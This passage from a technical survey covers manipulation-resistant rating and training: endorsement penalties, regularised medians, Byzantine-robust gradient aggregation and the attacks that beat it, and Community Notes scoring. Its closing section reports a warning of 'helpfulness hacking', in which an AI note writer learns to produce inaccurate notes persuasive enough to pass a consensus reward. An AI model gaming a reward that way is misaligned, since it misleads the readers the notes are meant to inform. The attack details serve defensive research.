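For any group H, one possible adjustment is to connect all its members to each other and cut them off from outsiders. If H were doing much worse than it could alone, this adjustment would have clearly helped. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the ones it made, so H must be doing nearly as well as it could alone. The argument applies to every group at once, and the system never has to decide which users are honest.

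H can also be a group of people who share a taste. The guarantee can hold for both fans of horror films and fans of musicals, even if each group's ratings mislead the other. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues' filter on inconsistent annotators changed the standard of harm for everyone.

*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), a doctoral thesis, shows how a map of relationships, such as a social network, could reduce the loss in a related problem, where users learn which of several advisers to follow. Without the map, the average extra loss per user after k decisions is of the order of √(kα), where α is the share of users who are manipulative. With the map, α becomes roughly the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative, so an attacker has to befriend honest users as well as create accounts. If half of all users are manipulative but only 1 percent of honest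 users' friends are, √α falls from 0.71 to 0.1.

Some problems don't allow this kind of protection. Christiano proves that if users must choose among many options and learn only the result of the one they chose, robust sharing of data helps essentially no more in the worst case than letting each user learn alone. His system for accepting or rejecting offers avoids this limit because it only filters what somebody else proposes and doesn't pick the best of hundreds of merchants selling the same product.

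The method also requires a lot of computation. It solves a large optimisation problem at every step, and the time this takes grows faster than the square of the number of users. The 2014 version assumes verifiable identities and does not guarantee that following the protocol is in honest users' own interest. Christiano notes that enough malicious users could still do great damage, and suggests charging each newcomer an entry fee that the system would redistribute to compensate honest users. He left the design of this fee as an open problem.

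### Making sponsors share the penalty

Another way to deter users from creating new identities is to let established users vouch for newcomers and penalize the endorsers if the newcomers behave badly. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) does this in a system called RepuLink, which combines endorsements with feedback on later interactions. A newcomer's initial reputation depends on their endorsers' reputations, so an honest newcomer with a reputable endorser doesn't have to start near zero.

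The endorsements each person gives add up to about one, so someone who endorses 100 accounts equally gives each a hundredth of their support. This limits how much reputation they can give to a crowd of fake accounts.

If account j receives negative feedback that adds up to N_j, the basic penalty is

1 − exp(−βN_j),

where β sets how sensitive the penalty is. The penalty then travels back along the chain of endorsements. At each step, the system multiplies it by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, and by the share of support that the endorser gave. Suppose β is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and an account has a negative total of 10. Its basic penalty is 0.63. An endorser who gave it half of their support receives a penalty of 0.16, and somebody who endorsed only that endorser receives 0.08. Positive feedback sends rewards back along the chain in a similar way, so it can pay to sponsor reliable newcomers.

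Endorsers therefore have a reason to check the people they vouch for. An attacker who sells endorsements also risks losing reputation with every bad account. But the penalty must be set carefully. Reputations across the network add up to one, so in a network of 1,000 accounts the average is 0.001. A penalty of 0.16 would wipe out a typical endorser's reputation unless rewards offset it.

Wu and Konstantinidis report that RepuLink did better than five other trust models on four measures in tests on real datasets. They also prove that its calculations converge to stable values, but unlike the Influence Limiter's bound, convergence doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do.

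The penalty formula is also vulnerable to floods of hostile ratings because it adds up all negative feedback without weighting it by the rater's reputation. New accounts with no standing could therefore give an honest member bad feedback and lower the reputation of everyone who had vouched for that member. The Influence Limiter avoids this because a new account starts with little weight and loses credit for a false rating once the true outcome is known.

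## Limits on each contribution, and why they fail without memory

The Influence Limiter needs a record of every rater and a later outcome to check it against. A platform that has neither can still limit every rater to the same small influence. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) propose such a rule in *Robust Sparse Voting*. One of the researchers belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a platform that recommends online videos based on volunteers' judgments. Each volunteer sees only a tiny fraction of the videos, so some videos get a few honest ratings and others get none.

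### When two votes move a median by six points

Hostile votes lowered the median only slightly when honest ratings were evenly spread, but they can lower it sharply when opinion is split. Suppose 501 people rate a video 9 and 500 rate it 3. The median of these 1,001 ratings is 9. If two hostile voters add zeros, the median becomes the 502nd rating from the bottom, which is a 3. The two votes lower the median by six points but lower the mean only from 6.00 to 5.99.

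The median also offers no protection for a video that no honest person has rated, because a single hostile voter then sets the score.

Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a property they call Lipschitz resilience. A rule has this property with limit L if removing any one voter's ratings changes each item's score by at most L, whatever ratings the others gave. F hostile voters can then move a score by at most F × L.

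On an unlimited scale, neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L. A single voter can move the mean without limit. For the median, the team's proof puts half of the honest voters at 0 and half at 2L, so one more voter can decide between the two, however many honest voters there are.

### A median with a default value

The team's solution is the quadratically regularised median. It adds a penalty for moving away from a default value d, and chooses the score z that minimises

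(z − d)²/(2L) + the sum over all voters of |z − rating|.

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The paper sets d at zero, but on a form from 0 to 10 a designer might prefer 5. At the minimum, the slopes of the two parts cancel, so

(z − d)/L = number of voters above z − number of voters below z,

where voters exactly at z can count as anything in between. One extra voter changes the right-hand side by at most 1. Moving z by L changes the left-hand side by 1, so the score never has to move further than L to restore the balance. It often moves less, because passing honest ratings on the way also helps to restore it.

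With L = 0.01 and a default of 5, the video with 501 nines and 500 threes scores 5.01. Two hostile zeros lower it to 4.99, and 100 zeros lower it by 1 point to 4.01, the most that the limit allows. With the evenly spread ratings from the earlier example, 100 zeros lower the score only from 5.83 to 5.67.

The limit also pulls a video's score towards the default when the voters are honest. If ten honest people all rate a video 9, it scores only 5.1. The next table shows how L affects hostile and honest voters.

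| L | Most that 100 hostile voters can move a score | Voters who must all give 9 to raise a score from 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 points | 40 |
| 0.01 | 1 point | 400 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 points | 4,000 |

When opinion is almost evenly split, the default almost entirely determines the score. With a default of 7, the split video would score 7.01 instead of 5.01, even if nobody changed their rating.

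The limit also applies to each item separately, so an account that rates 1,000 videos can move each one by up to L. The possible damage grows with the number of accounts. At L = 0.01, an attacker with 1,000 Sybil identities could move a video with few honest ratings across the whole scale.

A more general version of the rule gives each voter a weight w and lets that voter move a score by at most wL. A platform can then limit unknown accounts more strictly than known ones. *Solidago* (2022) describes Tournesol's scoring software, which starts with a group of trusted users and passes some of their trust to the people they vouch for.

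Raters also use scales differently. A harsh reviewer's 6 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 9, so a video rated mostly by harsh reviewers would get an unfairly low score. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, first rescales each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then compares voters who rated the same items to put everyone on a common scale, and takes the regularised median for each item. Hostile voters could distort the common scale as well as the final score, so the method limits their effect on both, using a limit of L/7 in each calculation to keep the combined effect within L.

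A stricter limit requires more participation here too. The team proves that Mehestan recovers preferences that all voters share if each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

ratings, and if every two voters have some items in common on which to compare them. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, a limit of 0.1 would require 1,280 ratings per item. Simulations with only 150 voters gave more encouraging results. A limit of 0.1 cost little accuracy when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were hostile. But the hostile voters all sent the same random scores, so the simulations didn't test a planned attack on one item.

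### A small bias in every round

Limiting each contribution works well when a platform calculates a score once from all the ratings. But training repeats its calculation thousands of times, each time starting from the previous result, so small effects can add up.

In distributed training, a server sends the current model to many machines. Each machine uses its own data to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The server combines these estimates into one update and sends out the new model. The estimates are noisy because each uses only a few examples. Some machines may also be faulty or hostile, and researchers call these Byzantine, after a classic problem about treacherous generals.

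A plain average of the machines' estimates is as easy to distort as an average of ratings, so researchers have proposed rules that limit each machine's effect. One takes the median of the estimates for each parameter. Another, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. A third, the geometric median, picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the estimates.

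Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that median rules can fail even when every machine is honest. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit half as common in the data as the one before. The two most common digits made up 75 percent of the images, and each machine used one image at a time, so most of the gradients came from those two digits and the median rules ignored the rest. Accuracy never rose above 75 percent. The cause is much the same as with the split video. A median can discard a large minority that an average would count.

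Hostile machines can do more damage by sending values close to the honest ones. In an attack called "a little is enough", they estimate how much the honest messages vary and add a bias small enough to fall within that variation. Suppose 11 of 25 machines are hostile, and the 14 honest estimates of one parameter's gradient follow a normal distribution. The hostile machines all send a value 1.06 standard deviations below the honest average. About two of the honest estimates are lower still, so the median, the 13th value from the bottom, comes from a hostile machine. That value doesn't look unusual, because more than a quarter of honest estimates are at least as far from the average. With 5 hostile machines out of 25, the same calculation gives a bias of about 0.25 standard deviations.

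The hostile bias accumulates faster than honest errors because it points the same way in every round, while honest errors partly cancel. Over 10,000 rounds, a bias of 0.25 standard deviations per round adds up to 2,500 standard deviations, but independent errors of one standard deviation typically add up to only about 100. The honest gradients pull the model back more strongly as it moves away from its best parameters, so it may settle at a wrong point instead of drifting forever.

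*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) confirmed that the attack depends on this persistence. Training with the trimmed mean went normally when the attack reversed direction every round.

### Why rules without memory keep an error

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this problem if it ignores what each sender did in earlier rounds. Their theorem covers every rule whose result would stay the same if somebody shuffled the senders' names separately in each round. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all fit this description, and so would the regularised median if a server applied it afresh each time. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected error stays at least of the order of

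δσ²/μ.

Here δ is the share of hostile machines, and σ² is the variance of an honest machine's gradient estimate. The curvature μ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The error is the difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. The theorem also assumes a minimum number of machines, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

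The proof describes two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the right answers differ. For example, there might be 1,000 machines and a model with one parameter, x, with σ = 1, μ = 1 and δ = 0.24.

In one situation, every machine is honest. Each sends an estimate of the gradient that is usually x, but 4 percent of the time it is x − 5. The average is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2. In the other situation, honest machines always send x, and the best value of x is 0. But 240 machines are hostile, and in each round about 40 of them send x − 5 to imitate the first situation.

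A rule that ignores the senders' history gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. A compromise of 0.1 would be wrong in both. More rounds don't help, because they supply the same mix of messages. In the general proof, the two best values differ by σ√(δ/6)/μ, which leads to the error above.

Keeping track of which machine sent each value would solve the problem. After 100 rounds with only honest machines, about 98 percent would have sent x − 5 at least once. With hostile machines among them, 760 of the 1,000 would never have sent it.

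Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes call this failure divergence, but their theorem proves only that some error remains, possibly a small one. If machines use more examples for each estimate, σ² falls, and so does the minimum error. The error can become very large when μ is close to zero, which means the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point.

### A running average for each sender

The remedy is to have each machine send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of only the latest one. In each round it calculates

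new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient,

where β sets how much of the past it keeps. If the noise in each round is independent, averaging multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). A constant bias keeps its full size, so it becomes easier to see.

| β | Standard deviation of honest noise after averaging | Size of a bias of 1, relative to that noise | Size of a bias of 0.25, relative to that noise |
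|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 14.1 | 3.5 |

At β = 0.99, averaging shrinks honest noise about 14-fold, so a constant bias of one original standard deviation stands out clearly. Hostile machines can skip the averaging and send anything, but to avoid detection their messages must now blend in with honest ones that vary much less. After a sudden change in the true gradient, the averages take about 69 rounds to reflect half of it.

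The server then applies centred clipping, which limits how far each message can pull the result from the previous one. If v is the previous result, m is a machine's message, n is the number of machines and τ is the clipping radius, then

new result = v + (1/n) × the sum over all machines of (m − v) × min(1, τ/|m − v|).

Suppose v is 2 and τ is 0.5. Four honest machines send 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, and a hostile one sends 50. A plain average would be 11.6. Clipping treats the hostile message as 2.5, so the new result is 2.1. Each machine can move the result by at most τ/n, a limit much like L. But the server measures the distance from the last result, so earlier rounds affect how it treats each new message.

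With both steps, the error no longer has to stop at a fixed minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the true gradient, which is zero where training should settle, shrinks roughly like

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + δ)),

where T is the number of rounds. With 25 machines and a fifth of them hostile, the term in brackets grows from 0.04 to 0.24, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Adding honest and hostile machines in the same proportion reduces only the 1/n part.

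The proof for centred clipping applies only when at most 10 percent of the machines are hostile, and it contains a constant of 4,000 that the researchers did not try to reduce. It is therefore more useful for explaining why the method should work than for predicting how well it will work in practice.

In the paper's experiments, 25 machines trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It gives the number of hostile machines as 5 in one place and 11 in another. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all tests, with results close to those of training without attackers.

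Özfatura and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 5 hostile machines out of 25. Under the "a little is enough" attack, centred clipping with a radius of 1 reached 36.9 percent accuracy without momentum, 80.1 percent with momentum at β = 0.9, and 84.6 percent at β = 0.99. Momentum also helped the trimmed mean, which improved from 49.6 percent without it to 82.9 percent at β = 0.99.

### An attack that uses the running average

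Özfatura and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits the same memory. The server publishes its model after every round. Anyone who receives two successive models and knows the learning rate can work out the last update, which the server will use as the clipping centre v in the next round.

Earlier attackers added their bias to the current honest average. The distance between that average and the clipping centre v already used up part of the clipping radius, so the server shrank the bias. The new attack places the hostile messages around v, close enough to escape clipping. Any that escape shift the result, which becomes the next centre.

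Clipping checks how far a message is from v but ignores its direction. The attackers choose a direction roughly at right angles to the recent updates. Because momentum makes these updates change slowly, the hostile direction also changes slowly and the bias accumulates. At β = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the hostile messages were closer in direction to v than the honest average was. Their cosine similarity to v was 0.44, compared with 0.07 for the honest average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

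The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5 hostile machines out of 25. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Rule | Older attack, β = 0.99 | New attack, no momentum | New attack, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, radius 1 | 84.6% | 22.8% | 48.9% |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.1 | 80.1% | 20.3% | 64.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.9% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 72.3% | 37.8% | 52.6% |

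Momentum still helped every rule against the new attack, but even at β = 0.99 accuracy stayed 15 to 36 percentage points lower than against the older attack. With centred clipping at a radius of 1 and β = 0.99, accuracy fell from 85.1 percent with one hostile machine to 79.6 percent with two and 65.9 percent with three.

These results don't contradict the guarantee, because five machines out of 25 are twice the share that the proof for clipping allows. The proof also assumes that the clipping radius is adjusted to the noise and the momentum to the length of training. But developers have to choose fixed settings in advance, and the two teams disagree about how much the choice matters. Karimireddy and colleagues found that clipping worked with radii from 0.1 to 1,000 in tests without momentum. Özfatura and colleagues found that training became unstable at radii of 10 or more. At 0.1, it sometimes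 failed even without an attacker when the machines had different kinds of data.

### Hiding the centre or keeping a record

Özfatura and colleagues' own defence makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts the machines by how similar their messages are to the last result, then forms small groups at random, taking one machine from each part of the sorted list. For each group in turn, it averages the messages, clips that average and moves the centre to the new result, so attackers don't know which centre will apply to them.

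This brought accuracy close to normal at β = 0.9 under the attacks the team tried. It works less well when several hostile machines land in the same group. Other researchers have proposed random grouping, known as bucketing, and nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server averages similar messages before combining them. Both reduce the variation among honest messages, so hostile machines can hide less bias among them.

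Another approach is to keep a record of how far each sender has drifted from the others. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) tests one such method, SafeguardSGD, with a single hostile participant. A persistent bias adds up over the rounds until it crosses a threshold, and the system can then exclude the sender. Centred clipping gave no protection once the hostile gradients fell inside its radius, but SafeguardSGD detected most of these attacks. It missed the weakest ones, which changed accuracy by no more than 0.001.

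A record alone reacts too late to a sudden attack. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 10 machines, 4 of which were hostile and sent enormous random values. SafeguardSGD removes a sender only after using its message, so one round of these values ruined the training. Centred clipping withstood them easily. Karimireddy and colleagues also object that SafeguardSGD either excludes suspects for good, which is risky if the suspicion is wrong, or clears its list at intervals. A system that clips each message and keeps a record would cover sudden attacks as well as slow ones.

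### What would have to hold for human raters

A company could apply the same idea to people by comparing each rater's average deviation from the others over many ratings. Unlike the Influence Limiter, this needs no later outcome. But the results for machines depend on conditions that human raters often don't meet.

Above all, identities must stay fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same machines are hostile throughout. If a different set could be hostile in each round, their minimum error would apply to every rule, including those with memory. An attacker with free accounts can create this situation by using each account only once. The team suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Registration is easy in a data centre and realistic for paid annotators, but much harder for anonymous visitors to a website.

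Each rater must also contribute often enough for a bias to be detected. Averaging r independent ratings reduces the noise by a factor of √r. A constant bias of one standard deviation therefore reaches three standard errors after 9 ratings, but a bias of 0.25 standard deviations takes 144, and many users of a chatbot will never rate that many answers. On a platform with thousands of raters, some honest people would exceed this threshold by chance, so the platform would need even more evidence.

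Averaging over time works only if honest raters differ mainly by random noise. In Karimireddy and colleagues' model, all honest machines estimate the same gradient. But people have lasting differences in taste, and averaging makes those stand out just as it does a hostile bias. Machines with different data cause a similar problem. With two hostile machines, a clipping radius of 1 and β = 0.99, accuracy fell from 79.6 to 51.1 percent when Özfatura and colleagues gave the machines uneven mixes of pictures. Mehestan's common scale could remove differences in how harshly people rate, but not real disagreement about which answers are better.

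For memory to expose hostile raters, they also have to push in a consistent direction. Someone who rates 99 items honestly and then lies about one by five standard deviations has an average bias of 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that bias would take about 3,600 ratings, even if the rater kept lying at the same rate. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise exclude backdoor attacks, which change a model's behaviour only in special cases. A limit on each vote is more useful here. With L = 0.01, the lie can move its target by at most 0.01 points, whether or not anyone detects it, and the attacker needs 100 such accounts to move it by one point.

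## Community Notes: agreement across viewpoints and verdicts that resist reversal

Lasting differences in taste among honest people make hostile raters harder to spot, but a rating system can also use those differences as a defence. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, does this. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

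Since 2025, these raters have also judged notes written by AI. X lets developers submit them through a programming interface, and BOOM's *AI Joins X’s Community Notes, With Human Oversight* reports that they are scored the same way as human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026. They made up 7.4 percent of all notes and 13.9 percent of those that X rated Helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes also using the ratings as a reward to train AI writers.

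### How the score separates quality from viewpoint

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model that X fits to the ratings:

predicted rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The rater term is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers estimated from patterns of agreement, and they usually correspond to political orientation. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. But only the note term counts towards Helpful status, and it has to exceed 0.40.

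The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the rater and note terms and 0.03 for the viewpoints. Explaining a group's approval by a shared viewpoint, where one exists, therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by a high note term.

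For example, suppose the general level and every rater term are 0.17, so a "helpful" rating leaves 0.66 to explain. X scales the penalties by the average number of ratings per note, which was about 69 in Selvam and colleagues' data. If each rater's viewpoint f stays fixed, the note term a and the note's viewpoint b are the values that minimise

the sum over all raters of (rating − 0.34 − a − f × b)² + 10.3a² + 2.06b².

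The table gives the result when everyone rates the note "helpful".

| Raters and their viewpoints | Note term | Viewpoint product | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.49 | No |
| 100 at 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | No |
| 100 at 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 10 at 0.8 and 10 at −0.8 | 0.44 | 0 for the two groups | Yes |

Twenty raters from both sides raise the note term more than 100 from one side do. Adding more votes from one side hardly helps, because a group with viewpoint f can't push the note term above 0.66/(1 + 5f²), however large it is. This ceiling is 0.16 at f = 0.8 and below 0.40 for any group more than about 0.36 from the centre, whereas a Bradley–Terry ranking has no such ceiling.

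The protection is weaker near the centre, as the third row shows, so X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, by Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), points out a related problem with new raters. The penalty keeps their viewpoints close to zero until they have rated enough notes, so the model treats them as neutral and their ratings affect the note term most.

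### Raters with a record

Contributors need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). At first they can only rate notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that their Rating Impact rises when their ratings match a note's final verdict and falls when they don't, and that they need a minimum score before they can write notes. They lose the ability to write if at least three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful. These rules may pressure contributors to side with the expected majority.

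X also uses records to decide whose ratings count. As Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* described the system in 2024, X calculates the scores twice and leaves some raters out of the second round. To stay in, a rater needs at least 10 ratings and a record of at least 0.66, where

record = (s − 10h)/t.

Here t is the number of valid ratings, s is how many of them matched the final verdict, and h is how many notes the rater called helpful despite strong signs of harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict, so an attacker can't build a record by copying known verdicts.

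Unlike the Influence Limiter, Community Notes scores raters by how often they match the crowd's own verdicts. An attacker who matches 20 verdicts can then contradict ten more before their score falls below 0.66. If hostile ratings keep a good note from reaching a verdict, those ratings don't count against the attacker.

The basic model gives all qualified raters equal influence on the note term. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose judgments, after adjusting for viewpoint, closely match the quality estimates from all the ratings. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US presidential election, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the basic model's accuracy on notes with many ratings. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. But like am-ELO, it could end up giving hostile raters more influence if they dominate.

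### The margin and the lock

X's open scoring code lets a Helpful note keep its status until its score falls more than 0.01 below the threshold it had to reach, which is normally 0.40. Without this margin, a note with a score near 0.40 could appear and disappear with every few ratings.

Suppose a note has ten "helpful" ratings from each side, as in the last row of the table. If two hostile raters at −0.8 then rate it "not helpful", its score falls from 0.44 to 0.391. With a single threshold of 0.40 the note would disappear, but the margin keeps it on display. A third hostile rating lowers the score to 0.373, and X takes the note down.

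If the two hostile ratings had come first, the same 22 ratings would also have produced a score of 0.391, but X would never have displayed the note. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the ratings, but unlike Elo, the rule favours early results.

This can protect a wrong verdict too. Suppose the two "not helpful" ratings were honest and the note is still not displayed, with a score of 0.391. Two fake accounts, one on each side, rate it "helpful" and raise the score to 0.407, so X displays it. If X later deletes both fake ratings, the score returns to 0.391 but the note stays up.

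The margin is too small to help or hurt much. It is equivalent to less than one hostile vote on a note with 20 ratings, and to about seven on a note with 500. The lock matters more, because X fixes a note's status after two weeks, regardless of later ratings.

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Becoming Helpful | Note term above 0.40, note's viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least four "helpful" ratings from each side |
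| Losing Helpful status | Note term below 0.39 |
| Becoming Not Helpful | Note term below −0.05, or low ratings from both sides |
| Locking the status | Two weeks after the note's creation |

These are the standard values, and X sets stricter ones for some notes. Community Notes (2025) defines "low ratings from both sides" as an average of 0.4 or less on each side, with at least three raters per side, and a mean of the two averages no higher than 0.3.

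### Attackers who imitate the other side

The rule that blocks 100 like-minded raters also gives a few raters who seem to disagree with them a large influence on a note's score. If four raters at −0.8 join the 100 at 0.8 in calling the note "helpful", its score rises from 0.15 to 0.42, whereas four more raters at 0.8 would leave it at 0.15. An attacker can therefore benefit from accounts that appear to belong to the other side.

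Selvam and colleagues tested whether attackers could create such accounts. X publishes ratings only after 48 hours, so they trained a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text. They simulated 100 accounts, gave each a target viewpoint and had it rate 100 randomly chosen notes as a person with that viewpoint would. When they refitted X's model, the accounts' viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. In the example above, six raters at −0.4 would be enough to raise the score to just over 0.40.

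The team next took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to become Helpful. The table gives the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Attackers between −0.4 and 0.4 | Attackers between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes not yet Helpful) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

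The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent assumes a wider range of viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. With the range they reached, it is 7.0 percent. The bottom row looks worse partly because it includes notes that were already close to 0.40.

The team also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Fitting the note amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The note term is the line's height at zero. If 40 raters at 0.5 all approve, the note term in the example is 0.26. Adding one "not helpful" rating from a rater at 1 tilts the line down on that side and raises the note term to 0.31.

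These calculations all assume that nobody else votes after the attack, but displaying a note attracts more ratings. In the example with four imitators, one honest "not helpful" rating at −0.8 would lower the score to 0.388, and X would remove the note. If that rating arrived after two weeks, it would change nothing. The wrong verdict would also improve the records of attackers who had voted early and damage those of honest raters who had voted against the note.

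Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with ten accounts at $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans at $3 a month. This seems too low for a first attack, because the 100 preparatory ratings per account would cost another $50 at the team's own rate of 5 cents each. New accounts would also have to wait six months. But attackers can reuse the accounts.

### Hostile minorities that suppress notes

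Truong and colleagues studied the opposite aim, keeping good notes hidden. They generated 1.84 million ratings by 10,750 simulated raters on 20,000 notes, matching the mix of ratings to real data. They then ran X's open-source code from June 2025 on these ratings. Because they had set each note's true quality, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even when all raters were honest and neither side was polarised, 30 to 40 percent of the notes that deserved Helpful status stayed unpublished.

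The hostile raters rated poor notes normally but reversed their ratings on good ones. When they made up about 12 percent of all raters and always did this, no good note was published. In another test, they attacked only good notes from one side. At about 20 percent of raters, they suppressed all of them without affecting the other side's notes. The share of the targeted side's notes that X would have published fell from around 20 percent to 1 percent.

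The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from a particular side. Depending on the combination of these conditions, attackers had to make up between 5 and 19 percent of all raters to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

The filter on raters' records removed most hostile raters when there were few of them. When hostile raters exceeded about 12 percent, they shifted the verdicts so much that their own ratings matched the verdicts, and the filter stopped working.

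These are shares of all raters, so if they carried over to the 1.15 million people in the real data, 12 percent would be about 138,000 accounts. Suppressing a single note takes far fewer accounts, since attackers can choose which notes to rate. In the earlier example, three hostile ratings were enough to remove a note with 20 honest ratings. The simulated raters behaved as X's model assumes, so the results show how the algorithm could fail but don't measure how often it does.

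### X's replies and what they cost

*Gaming Consensus*, four of whose seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, describes several defences beyond the basic model. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, which makes it riskier for attackers to reuse accounts. It also recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. The requirement for four "helpful" ratings from each side adds little protection, because the imitators already supply them.

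Working with the Stanford researchers, the team added a check based on raters whom X selects. Community Notes announced that it would compare a note's score with its score from randomly sampled raters, and Selvam and colleagues say that a large enough difference blocks Helpful status. If X sampled 1 percent of contributors for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. The check can only block Helpful status, so it doesn't restore a good note that attackers have suppressed.

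Other defences delay honest notes. In March 2025, Community Notes began waiting 30 minutes before showing any note that reached the Helpful threshold, so that it could collect more ratings. If a separate model predicts that a note will lose its status, the delay can last up to 180 minutes. X also let this model delay up to 60 percent of the notes that would keep their Helpful status, up from 25 percent. A longer wait gives honest raters time to correct a brief attempt to manipulate the ratings, but the misleading post keeps spreading in the meantime.

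These delays are short compared with the time notes spend waiting for agreement. The research group DDIA found that notes took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). R Street Institute found a median of about six hours from writing to first verdict in its later data. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods and a few very late notes can raise an average sharply.

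Most notes never get that far; 88.1 percent of those in Selvam and colleagues' data still needed more ratings. On divisive subjects, more ratings may not help, because a rule that requires agreement from both sides lets either side block true notes as well as false ones. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a false rumour in posts with about 25 million views. Contributors wrote 60 notes on it, of which 51 debunked the claim, but none became Helpful. Fifty of the accurate notes had stalled despite plenty of ratings. The title of a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, makes the same criticism.

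### Agreement as a training reward

Li, De and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback, in which a reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note. It would combine these predictions into an expected note term and use that as the reward. A note that pleased only one side would receive a low reward. Because all readers see the same note, a model couldn't please each group with a different answer, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did.

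The reward would still measure agreement rather than accuracy. Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write inaccurate notes that are persuasive enough for raters on both sides to accept. Training could also produce bland notes that offend nobody. They suggest rewarding novel approaches as well as high scores, and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note.

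So far, raters seem to like AI-written notes. R Street Institute found that 88.8 percent of those that received a verdict were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of human-written ones. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the two groups covered different posts, because X at first let AI writers propose notes only where users had asked for one. X now gives its best AI writers feedback on how people rated their notes, which developers could use for training. If they did, a few accounts that faked a consensus on one note could also affect future notes.

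AI writers can also produce notes faster than people can rate them. Their share of new notes rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026, and Indicator, a news site, later put their share of Helpful notes at around 22.9 percent. R Street Institute calculates that AI writers use 304 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 908 for human writers. But if notes increase faster than raters, each note will have fewer honest ratings, and an attacker will need fewer accounts to change its score.
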